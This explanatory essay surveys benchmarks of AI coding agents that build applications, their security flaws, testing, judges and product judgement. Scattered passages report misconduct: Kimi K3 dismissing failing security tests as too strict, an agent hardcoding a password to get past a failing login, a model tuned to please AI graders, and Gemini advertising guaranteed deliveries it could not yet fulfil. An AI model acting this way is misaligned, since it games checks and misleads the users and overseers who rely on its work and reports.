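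### What the Vibe Code Bench scores mean

The 100 specifications in *Vibe Code Bench* fall into three groups: 24 applications that people might make for themselves, such as a habit tracker; 45 that someone starting a business might build, such as a service for reserving parking spaces; and 31 internal tools for companies, such as a system for approving purchases. GPT-5 drafted the specifications and product managers edited them. Half are for validation, and the published scores come from the other half.

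One specification describes Zeeter, a network for short messages, in about a page with no programming vocabulary. Members can write posts of up to 280 characters, edit and delete only their own posts, and follow, like and comment. Guests can only read. One workflow test has a user try to publish a post of 281 A's and checks that this fails, then has the user publish one of 280 B's and checks that it appears.

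The agent works alone for up to five hours. It has a command line, a browser, a ready-made database and login service, and practice versions of a payment system and an email server. A second AI agent then runs the workflow tests in a browser. The full set of 964 workflows has 10,131 steps. A workflow passes if at least 90% of its steps succeed, so a workflow with fewer than ten steps passes only if all of them do. The results depend on how accurately the second agent judges each step; the model the researchers chose agreed with human testers on about 86% of steps.

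In March 2026, the best of 16 models was OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, with 61.8%. It took about $12 and 76 minutes per application. Claude Opus 4.6 came close, with 57.6%, for under $9 and in 21 minutes. The average for GPT-5.3-Codex hides a wide range:

| Type of application | Workflow tests passed by GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|
| For personal use | 77% |
| For a new business | 63% |
| Internal company tool | 49% |
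| No payments or email | 71% |
| Both payments and email | 30% |

No model scored above 21% on the eight hardest applications. A low figure was inevitable because the researchers defined "hardest" by how badly the models did, but it is a baseline for later progress. Fable 5.2 averaged 93.8% over all 50 applications. Even if it got everything else right, it must have averaged at least 61% on those eight, so the improvement can't have come only from easy applications. By the same reasoning, it must have passed at least 80% of the tests for internal company tools.

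Prices have also fallen. A version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a Chinese model, scores 87.7%, far above anything available in March, for 58 cents per application. Checking an application costs $10 to $20, which for many models is now more than the cost of building it.

The scores don't measure security, visual design or code quality, and they cover only websites built with a single set of tools. When models chose their own tools, the applications varied too much to test uniformly, so the researchers prescribed the tools and added several pages of technical instructions, including how to connect the database and what to do before submitting. Someone with an idea for an app wouldn't write those pages, but a company that sells an app builder could include them in its product.

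### Ordinary features and core functions

A scheduling tool needs logins, settings and lists of appointments, like many other products. People use it for its core function, which is finding a free time without giving the same slot to two clients. *SWE-Marathon-Ext* (Chauhan, Varia and colleagues, 2026) tested both shared features and core functions by having AI models build 12 clones of well-known business products from scratch.

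The products included Calendly for appointments, Shopify for online shops, Figma for design, Zendesk for customer support and Google Docs. Eight models each built every product three times, for a total of 288 builds. Experts wrote a specification, a reference version and hidden tests for each product, and accepted a task only after the reference version had scored 100% three times in a row. Half of each build's score came from automatic checks of the program behind the screen, with 39 to 187 checks per product. The other half came from an AI agent that tried to use the application in a browser.

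GPT-5.6 Sol had the best average, 74%. GPT-5.5 followed with 73%, Grok 4.5 with 67% and Claude Opus 4.8 with 65%. The other four models scored between 27 and 42%. Ordinary features did much better than core functions, as these averages over all eight models show:

| Product cloned | Core function | Ordinary features passed | Core function passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopify | Correct stock when customers check out at the same time | 72% | 8% |
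| Rippling | Leave that builds up with length of service | 84% | 23% |
| Calendly | Free slots that are right in every time zone, with no double-booking | 84% | 33% |
| Zendesk | Deadlines counted in business hours | 91% | 49% |
| Google Docs | Merging edits that people make at the same time | 84% | 60% |
| Tableau | Charts that match the data | 80% | 66% |

These gaps look larger than they should. For each product, Chauhan and colleagues compared the group of tests that the models handled best with the group they handled worst, and the two would differ somewhat even if core functions were no harder than the rest. Their figures for three other products, HubSpot, Zapier and Notion, are 0 to 2%, the same as the scores for using those clones through a browser, so a poor interface may have been the cause. The averages also include four weak models.

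The individual failures are more convincing. In 22 of the 24 Shopify builds, two customers could buy the last item in stock. With only two successes among 24 builds, at least six of the eight models must have failed all three times. It can happen like this:

1. One lamp is left. Anna and Ben press "Buy" at almost the same moment.
2. The program looks up the stock for Anna and finds one lamp.
3. Before it has recorded her purchase, it looks up the stock for Ben and also finds one lamp.
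4. It confirms both orders.

The usual remedy is to make the check and the purchase a single step that no other request can interrupt. Programmers have known how to do this for decades, and the models' training data surely covers it. But an agent that tests its shop as one customer at a time will never find the fault. The judge in Vibe Code Bench would miss it too, because it works through each task in one browser session, so a shop could pass all its tests there and still sell the last lamp twice.

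Of the 24 Calendly clones, 16 gave the same slot to two people, and 18 offered appointments during the hour skipped when the clocks go forward in spring, because they calculated with local clock times and never used a time zone database. Of the 24 Notion clones, 23 accepted a malformed date or an invalid choice in a multiple-choice field, and 18 of the 24 Figma clones let users into other people's private workspaces.

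In some builds, the screen and the program behind it didn't match. GPT-5.5 built most of the logic for its HubSpot clone correctly, and the clone passed about 85% of the automatic checks. But it passed only 14% of the browser tests, because users had no way to reach the features. GPT-5.6 Sol's builds tended to have the opposite problem, with actions that seemed to succeed on the screen but changed the stored data incorrectly or not at all. Seroter's hotel notes had the same problem.

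The strongest models did much better than the averages. Chauhan and colleagues used automatic checks to test three things that often go wrong: simultaneous use, time calculations and invalid input. GPT-5.5 failed 19% of the checks and GLM-5.2 failed 73%.

Mercor, which published the test in August 2026, sells data and evaluation services to AI developers, so it benefits commercially when a test exposes weaknesses that more data might fix. The test also predates the newest models. The four strongest models it tested score between 69 and 83% on the November leaderboard of Vibe Code Bench, well below Fable 5.2. Newer models would probably do better on the clones too, but Vibe Code Bench doesn't simulate simultaneous customers, so we can't tell from its scores whether they still oversell the last lamp.

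### Why no test uses a bare sentence

Three further tests give lower scores, partly because of their requirements and partly because of the models tested. In Ran and colleagues' test of 12 models on 101 Android apps, GPT-5 did best with 18.8% working apps, and half of the working apps still crashed at least once. In Pan and colleagues' RAL-Bench, models write each of 38 programs in one pass without being able to run it, and none scored above 45%. In *VISTA*, by Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), agents built 18 applications from professional designs. Grok 4.6 scored highest on the web, with 0.553 out of 1, and GPT-6 Astra scored highest on Android, with 0.378. The score for each button or field multiplies how well it is placed by how well it works, so one that is half right on both gets a quarter of the credit. The scoring is strict, but 90% of the audited web applications also had at least one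 control that did nothing.

The tests also differ in how much they tell the builder:

- In *Vibe Code Bench*, the agent gets up to a page in everyday language, plus the technical instructions.
- Pan and colleagues give a short requirement and a list of the modules that the tests will look for.
- Chauhan and colleagues name a familiar product and specify in detail the commands that other programs can send to it.
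- Ran and colleagues describe every feature, put the test cases into words and supply the internal name of each button.
- Guo and colleagues provide a picture of every page, the position of its components and written requirements.

The shortest of these is still much longer than a one-sentence product description, because a fair test can check only what the request settles. Suppose the whole request for Zeeter had been "a website where people post short messages". A builder might reasonably allow 500 characters, and the test with 281 letters would fail a good application. The researchers required every tested feature to be in the specification or to follow clearly from it in a qualified engineer's judgment. Krishnan explains that they wanted independent developers to be able to pass every test, so they made the specifications longer than the prompts people usually type into such tools, though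 much shorter than a company's full requirements document.

The alternative is to test only what every reasonable version of the product would share. For the short-message site, that might be writing a post and seeing it appear. Such a test would be fair but very easy, and it would miss most of what makes the product good or bad.

People do build applications from single sentences, but somebody has to judge the result by eye. The engineer at Anthropic also tried the prompt "Build a fully featured DAW in the browser using the Web Audio API." (A DAW is a program for recording and mixing music.) A planning agent expanded it into a full specification, and the build took about four hours and cost $124. The checking agent reported that users couldn't move pieces of music along the timeline and, a round later, that the record button switched on and off without recording anything. The engineer made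 a short piece of music with the final version but called it far from a professional program. It's impossible to say whether the program should score 40% or 80%, because nobody had defined "fully featured".

The benchmark scores therefore measure only how well a builder carries out a specification. With a one-sentence description, the builder must also write the specification, so the chance of a good result is the chance that the specification suits the user multiplied by the chance that the builder then carries it out correctly. A score of 94% is evidence about the second probability. The first depends on the choices the description leaves unstated, and it is close to 1 for a user who would be happy with any reasonable habit tracker.

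### When an existing program is the specification

Two projects in 2026 show what agents can do when nothing about the product is left to decide. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes the first. Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, consisted of about 535,000 lines in the programming language Zig. Claude translated it into another language, Rust, in 11 days, supervised by one engineer.

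The second is GitHub's rebuild of the software behind its Copilot agent, which the newsletter Engineer's Codex reported in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026). GitHub produced more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. One engineer led most of the work, with support from a team. The engineer estimated that the AI cost around $120,000 and that the rebuild would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

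A one-sentence description leaves nearly everything to the builder, but an agent rebuilding a working program can run the original to answer any question about its behaviour, including questions nobody thought to write down. If the agent doesn't know what should happen when a file is empty, it can give the old program an empty file and see. It can also find mistakes by feeding the same input to both versions and comparing the results, without asking anyone what the program is for.

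That comparison makes such a large project feasible. A program with 10,000 behaviours, each right 99.9% of the time, would contain about ten errors on average, and the chance of having none would be about one in 20,000. The agent has to catch almost all of its mistakes, and it can find them by checking its work against the old version. Engineers still had to direct the rewrites, which involved no decisions about what the product should do. But the rewrites make it hard to argue that the amount of code is what holds agents back. The agents that built the Shopify clones had far less code to write, but they had no copy of Shopify to check it against.

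## Checking the result and running it for real users

Testing a program requires knowing what it should do. Software engineers call the source of that knowledge a test oracle. For the Bun rewrite, the oracle was the old program. A new product has no earlier version to compare against, so if its description is a single sentence, the builder has to judge the result by the same sentence it used to write the code.

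Suppose a café owner asks for "a loyalty app that gives customers a free coffee for every ten they buy". The owner means that customers pay for ten coffees and get the eleventh free, but the builder misreads this and makes the tenth free. It then writes a test that checks that the tenth coffee is free after nine purchases. The test passes, as would any other test based on the same misreading. The builder reports that everything works, and the café gives away one coffee in ten instead of one in eleven.

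A second agent that hasn't seen the code might read the sentence correctly and notice the mistake. But it knows no more about the café than the first, so it could easily misread the sentence the same way. The owner could tell in seconds whether the test is right if somebody described it in plain words.

### How many faults an agent's tests catch

An agent can also understand a description well but write poor tests for it. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) gave agents detailed specifications, typically more than 5,000 words long, for 165 existing programs and asked for a complete set of tests for each. The agents couldn't see the programs. The paper evaluated the tests using mutants, which are copies of a program with one requirement deliberately broken. If a set of tests is good, the original program passes all of them and every mutant fails at least one.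 The programs had an average of 74 mutants each, and their reference tests caught all of them.

| Model | Mutants its tests caught | Tests that were correct | Reference tests its own build passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96% | 92% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94% | 87% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78% | 67% |
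| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74% | 65% |

The last column comes from a separate task, in which the same models built the programs from the same specifications. The better models clearly interpreted the specifications correctly, and their tests were seldom wrong, but the tests left too much unchecked. One specification said that a search command accepts several files, and a mutant ignored the second file. Opus 5 caught it with a two-file test, while GPT-5.6 Sol tested the command with only one file. Another mutant produced a script for the wrong command shell. Opus 5's test requested that script but missed the error because it checked only that the script was long and mentioned the right commands.

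When GPT-5.6 Sol could also run the original program and see how it behaved, its tests caught 38.1% of the mutants, up only slightly from 37.7%. The quality of the description mattered much more. When the researchers replaced their specification with the developers' own documentation for 30 of the programs, the share Sol caught fell from 25.5% to 4.0%. A one-sentence description contains far less information than that documentation.

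We can put the best result into the earlier calculation for an application with 200 required behaviours. A builder that gets 99% of them right and repairs nine out of ten of its errors has an 82% chance of a flawless result. If it finds and repairs only 55% of its errors, the chance is

0.9955^200 ≈ 0.41.

That is still three times better than the 13% for a builder that repairs nothing. The figure is rough because mutants are subtle by design, and a dead button is easier to notice. But this testing would never find the free tenth coffee. The programs were all command-line tools, which users operate by typing, so the result may differ for websites.

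### What testing does for the builder

Models that test their work more tend to build better applications. In the March 2026 results of *Vibe Code Bench*, the number of times a model used a browser while building correlated with its score at 0.72, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. The correlation was the same after the researchers controlled for build time. GPT-5.2 used the browser 26 times per application and scored 53.5%, while the closely related GPT-5.2-Codex used it nine times and scored 37.9%.

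With only 16 models, though, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.35 to 0.9. The correlation also doesn't show that testing causes the better scores, since a stronger model might both test more and write better code.

An experiment can separate the two. Liang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *From Runnable Code to Shippable Applications*, had agents build 20 web applications with and without a testing tool. The tool opens the application in a browser, goes through a list of tests (each describing what a user does and what should then appear) and reports every failure to the builder. Agents in the control group got the same list but not the tool. The researchers tried three approaches: testing after each feature, testing the whole application at once, and letting the agent decide when to test. The first two allowed up to five rounds of testing.

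| Builder | Tester | Without the tool | Feature by feature | Whole application | Agent decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68% | 85% | 83% | 92% |
| MiniMax M3 | MiniMax M3 | 65% | 87% | 81% | 87% |
| Qwen3.5 | Qwen3.5 | 75% | 80% | 71% | 74% |
| Qwen3.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75% | 84% | 82% | 84% |

Testing helped the first two models a lot. Qwen3.5 gained little or nothing from testing its own work, because it often failed to click the right thing and then reported the problem as a fault in the application. It reported a failure in 56% of its test runs, compared with 21% when Sonnet did the testing. These false alarms led the builder to repair features that already worked, and it ran out of rounds before it reached the real faults.

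However, the experiment left out the oracle problem. The tests in the list were human-written versions of the tests that decided the final score, so the gains show what an agent can do once someone has defined correct behaviour. When Sonnet 4.6 had to derive the tests from a short request, it covered 89% of what the human testers had checked. It tended to miss details such as confirmation messages and whether a change persisted.

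Liang and colleagues address this by showing the user the list of proposed tests before building starts. In a small trial, three developers corrected the tests and then had nothing more to do until the application was ready. The café owner could probably do this too, and would have a good chance of spotting a line that says the tenth coffee is free, though reading two dozen such lines is more work than typing a sentence.

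### How far to trust the judges

Benchmarks also need judges, and judges can disagree. *Vibe Code Bench* had three people and four AI models mark the same steps in 18 applications as passed or failed. Pairs of judges agreed on between 31.8% and 93.6% of the steps.

All the low figures involve GPT-5.2. The three people agreed with one another on 89 to 94% of the steps, and the other three models agreed with the people on 84 to 88%. GPT-5.2 agreed with the people on 32 to 48%, which is worse than tossing a coin, yet it was among the best builders in the same test. As a judge, it cost 9 cents per workflow, against $1.48 for the far more reliable Claude Sonnet 4.6, so a team short of money might well have picked GPT-5.2.

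A published score therefore means little until we know who judged it and how often that judge agrees with people. Scores from tests with different judges aren't comparable. Within one test, big differences between models are still informative, but the gap between 93.8% and 92.4% at the top of the November leaderboard is too small to matter.

The judge may also wrongly pass steps more often than it wrongly fails them, which would make the applications look better than they are. If a workflow has ten steps, at least nine of which must succeed, and the judge wrongly fails 14% of good steps at random, a flawless application would score only about 58%. Scores above 90% are therefore possible only if wrong failures are rare.

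### From working to operable

A perfect score on the workflow tests would still leave out most of what it takes to run an application for the public. For the café's loyalty app, with 2,000 customers and a way to pay in advance, that includes:

- access control: customers see only their own purchases, and only staff can add free coffees;
- secrets: the keys that let the app use its database and payment service stay where visitors can't read them;
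- payments: a customer who taps "Pay" twice on a slow connection pays once, and refunds work;
- backups: if someone deletes the customer list, the owner can get it back;
- load: the app survives the morning rush, and a stranger can't create a million accounts with a script;
- legal duties: in many countries, the owner has to say what data the app keeps and delete it on request;
- updates: somebody installs security fixes for the ready-made components in the app;
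- support: somebody responds when the app stops working on a Saturday.

An agent can write the code for much of this, and hosting companies handle some of the rest. Faults often appear where one party assumes that another has done the job. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) describes an application that saved backup copies of its database, which contained people's names, email addresses and encoded passwords. The agent assumed that the user would keep these files private, but the user apparently didn't know this was necessary and published them with the rest of the code.

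### How secure the applications are

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, became hugely popular in January 2026. Its founder said he hadn't written a single line of the code. The site worked and people wanted it, so by the usual measures it was a success. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the cloud security company Wiz, describes what its researchers found within minutes of looking at the site.

Moltbook sent every visitor's browser a key to its database. This is normal for sites that use Supabase, Moltbook's database service, but it is only safe if rules in the database limit what each visitor can read and change. Moltbook had no such rules, so anyone with the key could read 35,000 email addresses, the agents' private messages and the login tokens of 1.5 million agents, and could edit any post. Moltbook also didn't limit how fast people could register agents, and the 1.5 million belonged to about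 17,000 people. According to CTech, a second researcher who had found the security hole told reporters that the site became popular before anyone thought to check the database.

The same gap is common elsewhere. Lovable, a popular tool for building applications from plain language, also tends to use Supabase. Cybernews' *Apps built on Lovable AI expose passport details and 200,000 chat messages* reports on a scan by the German security firm Crissy Field. Of 34,545 Lovable projects with a Supabase database, 24,664 (71%) returned records to someone who wasn't logged in. Some of those records may be public on purpose, like a restaurant's menu. Email addresses are less likely to be, and the researchers could read them on 7,403 sites (21%). One database contained more than 1,000 passport records. Lovable replied that the problem affects Supabase users in general.

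Deng and colleagues studied fewer applications in more depth. They chose 200 that were live on the web and had at least 90% of their code written by AI. Four AI audits of each application produced 11,150 warnings in total, and further checks and two human experts reduced these to 1,186 confirmed flaws. Of the 200 applications, 91% had at least one flaw, and two thirds of the flaws were serious. Faulty access control was the most common kind, affecting 64% of the applications. The code for all 200 was public, so commercial products may differ.

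More than half of the flaws were violations of security rules that the user hadn't mentioned. Another 15% were shortcuts that made sense only for a demonstration. In one application, the login code contained a note to add a password check later. Nobody added it, so anyone could log in with just a registered email address.

#### What happens when nobody mentions security

Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested this under controlled conditions in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*. They removed the code around 150 security flaws in real software and asked agents to write it again, which meant filling in a function, writing whole files or rebuilding a larger part of the program. The specifications didn't mention security. Hidden tests then checked whether the new code worked and whether it withstood attacks.

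The six models produced working code in 74 to 91% of the tasks. Claude Fable 5 most often produced code that both worked and resisted the attacks, in 25.1% of the tasks, compared with 16 to 25% for the others. Rebuilding a larger part didn't make the code less secure, perhaps because an agent that designs the whole module can decide where the security checks go.

In one task, Kimi K3 rebuilt a feature that imports files. It wrote 33 checks of its own, fixed a problem with damaged files, and passed all 14 hidden tests of whether the feature worked. But it failed all four security tests because the file reader it chose lets an uploaded file create objects inside the program, which attackers can exploit. None of its own checks covered this. In other tasks, when its tests revealed a security problem, it sometimes left the code unchanged and dismissed the test as too strict.

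The models did best on errors that careful programmers avoid anyway, such as writing past the end of a block of memory, where 34% of attempts succeeded. They did worst when the code had to keep certain information private. Only one of 144 attempts succeeded, because what counts as private depends on who will use the program, and that information wasn't in the specification.

These results are worse than an average application would produce, because every task makes it easy to repeat a mistake somebody had already made. Another test, BaxBench, runs attacks against the part of an application that runs on a server, after an AI has written it. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports three sets of runs without any security reminder, in which 51 of 73 working programs (70%) resisted every attack. Neither figure measures the share of all AI-built applications that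 are secure.

Simple instructions can improve the code considerably. When Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for code free of plausible vulnerabilities, the share of GPT-5.6 Sol's code that was both working and secure rose from 25% to 46%. Deng and colleagues recreated the situations that had led to 70 of the flaws in their study and gave new agents the same tasks. The agents repeated the flaw in 26% of runs, but in only 11% when told that the code should be ready for production. A detailed prompt with technical instructions raised the rate to 46%, apparently because the agent followed the instructions too literally. A user who knows a little about programming might therefore get worse results than one who types a plain sentence.

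A company that sells an app builder can add the helpful sentence itself, so this part of the problem looks fairly easy to reduce. It won't go away entirely, because in a fifth of the runs that repeated a flaw, the agent had recognized the risk, and often it just wrote a warning or a comment instead of fixing the code.

### Whether people do any better

People also ship software with faults. Each flaw in Wu and colleagues' test comes from real software, most of it presumably written by people, and the original programmers would score zero on those tasks. A score of 25% is therefore no evidence that agents are worse than people.

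Direct comparisons of AI-generated and human code are rare. CodeRabbit, a company that sells automated code review, found 1.7 times as many problems in AI-generated code as in human code, according to *VibeGuard* (2026). That count covers problems of every kind, and the models have changed since.

Deng and colleagues print their results next to figures from OWASP, a non-profit organization that tracks security flaws in web applications. Faulty access control affected 64% of the AI-built applications, against 3.7% in the OWASP data. The researchers warn against comparing the numbers directly, because they examined every application's code intensively and OWASP's data differ in both scope and method. If someone searched ordinary small-business websites as thoroughly, the rate would surely be well above 3.7%.

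The larger difference may be in what happens after someone writes the code. At a software company, a colleague usually reads it and somebody tests it before release. An application built from a one-sentence request may go straight to the public. TechRadar's *Lovable accused of hosting malware-ridden apps exposing thousands of users* describes a Lovable-built education app whose access check blocked users who had logged in and admitted those who hadn't. The app exposed more than 18,000 people's records. The security researcher who found the error thought a human reviewer would probably have caught it. Lovable says it offers a free security scan before publication, but the builder decides whether to act on the results.

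Professionals with access to the best models make such mistakes too. According to *VibeGuard*, the head of Anthropic's Claude Code said in late 2025 that the tool had written all of his contributions to it. A mistake in how the company packaged Claude Code for release later caused a leak. The application code was fine, so a review of that code alone would have missed the fault.

### Changing it for months

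An application still needs changes once people are using it. The café might start selling sandwiches, the payment company might change its service, or a customer might find a bug. Each change to the application can break something that used to work, and there is little direct evidence on how well agents can maintain an application over months.

Over shorter periods, agents do break working features. When Liang and colleagues had agents repair a whole application at once, the test score fell from one round to the next at least once in 7 of 20 applications with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in 14 of 20 with MiniMax M3. Some of those drops may have been tester errors, but records of the work show that repairs to shared parts, such as navigation, sometimes broke features that had passed before.

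Deng and colleagues traced 18% of the security flaws they studied to later changes. In one application, the agent added a check on who was making a request, but applied it only to new features and left 11 older ones without it. In another, the login kept failing, so the agent added a way around it, with the password written into the code. This removed the error but let in anyone who read the code. The typical project in their collection spanned about eight days from first change to last, so these problems appear early.

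Good tests matter more for an application that keeps changing than for one that its owner builds once and leaves alone, because each change adds a small risk. One change a week comes to about 100 in two years. If each has a 1% chance of breaking something unnoticed, the chance that none of them does is about 37%, by the same arithmetic as for the 100 defaults. Tests that catch nine out of ten such breaks would raise this to about 90%. Tests that catch 55%, as in the best result from Egashira and colleagues, would raise it to about 64%.

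The development of Claude Code suggests that agents can keep changing a large program for a long time when experienced engineers direct them. An owner who can't read code has to rely on the agent or on the company that sells the tool. Futurism's *Vibe Coded Apps Are Spilling Users' Personal Information* reports that after a security firm found thousands of badly protected AI-built applications in the spring of 2026, Lovable, which sells such a tool, said creators are ultimately responsible for how their apps are configured. In a separate case that April, outsiders could obtain the source code of Lovable users' projects, including database passwords. The company first denied a breach, then blamed its documentation and the firm that handled its bug reports, and partly apologized later that day, according to The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days*.

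Moltbook's team made its first repair 83 minutes after Wiz reported the problem. The repair stopped strangers from reading the most sensitive data but still let them edit posts. The team needed three more repairs, with Wiz checking each time, to close the remaining holes. A café owner who received the same report could paste it into the agent and might well get a good repair. But without someone like Wiz to check, the owner couldn't tell whether the first repair was enough.

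## Deciding what is worth building

The café owner at least knew what the loyalty app was for. Now take the sentence *an app that helps carers share shifts*. A builder could fill in every detail sensibly, write faultless code and keep the data safe, and still end up with something that no carer opens twice. Avoiding that takes product judgement, which means deciding what to build, for whom, what to leave out and when it is good enough. A product team that received this sentence would have to decide, among other things:

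- Whose problem it is. Three siblings who take turns looking after their mother want to know who is coming on Thursday. An agency with 60 paid carers wants somebody at every visit and the hours sent to payroll.
- Which features to refuse. A running total of everyone's hours would be easy to add. It might make the sharing fairer, or it might start a quarrel that ends with somebody deleting the app.
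- What to trade away. Notes about medicines make a handover safer, but they put private medical facts on five people's phones. Every extra box to fill in also makes the app harder for an 80-year-old husband to use.
- When to stop adding things and let people use it.
- Whether to drop the idea. If most families manage well enough with a shared calendar and a group chat, the best decision may be to build nothing.

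These decisions determine what the product is, whereas the defaults discussed earlier are details of a product that somebody has already chosen. The last decision is especially awkward for a tool that turns sentences into applications, because a user who asks for an app expects to get one.

### Brooks's two kinds of difficulty

Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, divided the difficulties of software into essential and accidental (meaning incidental) ones in his 1986 essay *No Silver Bullet*. The essential difficulty is working out what the program should keep track of, how those things relate to each other, and what should happen in every situation. The accidental difficulty is expressing all this in a programming language and getting it to run well on a particular machine. Brooks thought the hardest part of building software was deciding exactly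 what to build, partly because clients usually don't know what they want.

Tools that reduce only the accidental difficulty have a limited effect. If a share *e* of the effort is essential and a new tool makes the rest *s* times as fast, the whole project becomes

1 / (*e* + (1 − *e*)/*s*)

times as fast. Suppose 30% of the effort is essential. A tool that makes the rest ten times as fast speeds up the project 2.7 times. A tool that did the rest instantly would speed it up only 3.3 times. Brooks believed that better programming languages and similar advances had already removed most of the accidental difficulty, and he predicted that no single technique would bring a tenfold improvement within ten years.

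Current AI doesn't fit the argument neatly, because Brooks counted much more than product judgement as essential difficulty. Designing the database, the rules and the responses to errors is also part of working out what the program should be, and coding agents now do that work. Anthropic's planning agent was dealing with essential difficulty when it turned one sentence about old-fashioned video games into 16 features. The agents whose shops sold the last lamp twice were dealing with it too, but less successfully.

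AI therefore reduces the first kind of difficulty, which raises Brooks's limit. If agents took over all the design work and left people only the product judgement, at perhaps 5% of the original effort, the limit would rise from 3.3 to 20. But the formula measures only effort. A team could build 20 times as fast and still build the wrong product, so we also need to know how well AI can choose the product.

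### Why judgement is harder to train than coding

AI companies improve their models partly by having them attempt tasks and rewarding success. This works best when success is easy to recognize. A test of whether the shift calendar saves an entry takes about a second, costs almost nothing and gives the same result every time. If it fails, the error often shows which part needs work. A model can make thousands of attempts in a day. Tests can be wrong or incomplete, as in the free tenth coffee example, but a developer can correct them and rerun everything.

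Feedback on the choice of product may take months. Families have to find the carers' app, persuade each other to install it and get into the habit of using it. If they give up, the idea may have been bad, but the first screen may also have been confusing, or a free rival may have appeared that week. Nobody can rerun the year without the app's running total of hours to see whether that feature was the problem. Many abandoned ideas leave no public record, so a model's training text probably covers successful products better than the decisions that made others fail.

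### Ratings, simulations and experiments

Since real success takes so long to appear, researchers look for something quicker to measure, such as expert opinion. In OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), expert graders compared work by models and people on tasks from 44 occupations, without knowing which was which. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 came very close to matching people, and that the win rate of OpenAI's models rose from about 10% to 35% in a year.

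Those models are long out of date, but the method has the same limits. Experts designed the tasks and supplied the instructions, so someone had already decided what was worth making. Even then, the models seemed weaker in occupations that involve working out what a client wants.

Experts also disagree with one another. Anthropic's TASTE test measures how well models judge AI safety research. Zvi notes in the newsletter issue *AI #195* that once the testers remove a shortcut, scores decline over time, and those of OpenAI's models fall below chance. A model with no taste should score near chance, so a model that scores below it must disagree with the answer key fairly consistently. Zvi suggests that the answers may partly be matters of opinion. Two good designers could likewise disagree about the running total of hours, and neither's rating would show what families would do with it.

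A model trained on ratings may also learn to please the rater. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but bad at working out what the user wanted, and very good at producing what an AI grader would score highly. This is one commentator's impression of a new model, but it fits what we would expect if a grader replaced the user in training.

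Simulated users are cheap and can be consulted as often as needed. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) has an agent run a simulated company from a command line. The agent can set prices, buy advertising, add capacity and spend money on research. It can then check how many customers have left and read their complaints about slow service on a simulated social network. A simulation like this lets an agent practise long-term decisions without waiting years for the results.

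However, somebody had to decide how the simulated customers behave. If the rules make them leave when the service is slow, an agent can learn to buy more capacity. That is sensible, but it was already implied by the rules. A simulation of carers would likewise contain its designer's beliefs about them, and it would include a brother who refuses to install another app only if somebody had thought of that case. If a language model played the carers, it would have learned from much the same text as the model that designed the app, and might well share its mistakes.

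Experiments with real users avoid this problem. A company can show one version of a product to half its visitors and another version to the rest, and see which does better. But this takes a lot of visitors. Suppose 4% of people who see the carers' app sign up, and a new version would raise this to 5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the company needs about

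7.84 × (0.04 × 0.96 + 0.05 × 0.95) / (0.05 − 0.04)² ≈ 6,700

visitors for each version. (The 7.84 comes from the two error rates.)

Sign-ups also capture only what is easy to count. People might open the app every day to check the running total because they are angry with their sister. A company that kept every feature that raised daily use would keep the running total.

### Fifteen real businesses

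In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a live experiment of this kind, three leading AI models each started five businesses with real money and chose the products themselves. According to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each business had $1,000, a bank account, a payment service, web hosting and a browser. It had to deliver within 24 hours and offer something that customers couldn't get just by asking a chatbot, and it could not send unsolicited messages to potential customers. The businesses launched on 30 November 2026, and all of them lost money.

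| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Astra sold nothing but came first because it spent the least. A model trained on this score would learn to launch as little as possible. The same measure might reward good products over three years, but over three days it mostly rewards caution.

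Fable made most of the sales. Nearly all its revenue came from two businesses with rather dull but urgent products: permit reports on energy rules for builders, and same-day programmes for funerals. The funeral business took in more money, $338, but also had the largest loss of all 15 businesses, $503. After 77 hours, it's impossible to say whether it was a good idea with expensive advertising or a bad idea.

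Making more changes didn't help much with that. According to GSMinfo's *ШІ-моделі від OpenAI, Anthropic і Google запустили 15 бізнесів*, a Ukrainian article on the test, Fable made about 63 changes to each business, including price tests. It averaged about two sales per business, too few to tell which changes were improvements.

The models may not be far from breaking even. Fable turned 1.7% of clicks into purchases, while Faisal gives about 4% as typical for businesses run by people. Fable's 11 sales imply roughly 650 clicks, which would have produced 26 sales at a 4% rate. At the same average price, its five businesses together would then have lost only about $70, ignoring the cost of filling the extra orders. Five businesses per model is a small sample, and many businesses started by people would also lose money in their first three days.

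The test also shows that a live experiment can reward the wrong behaviour. Gemini advertised video greetings from Santa with guaranteed delivery in 24 hours before it had hired any actors. Such a promise can increase sales long before customers complain.

### How models judge their own work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on three tasks from its own staff's work, and the models failed all three. Its *how close is ai to taking my job* describes this early trial and argues for more hand-graded tests of realistic work, because conventional benchmarks share the same bottlenecks.

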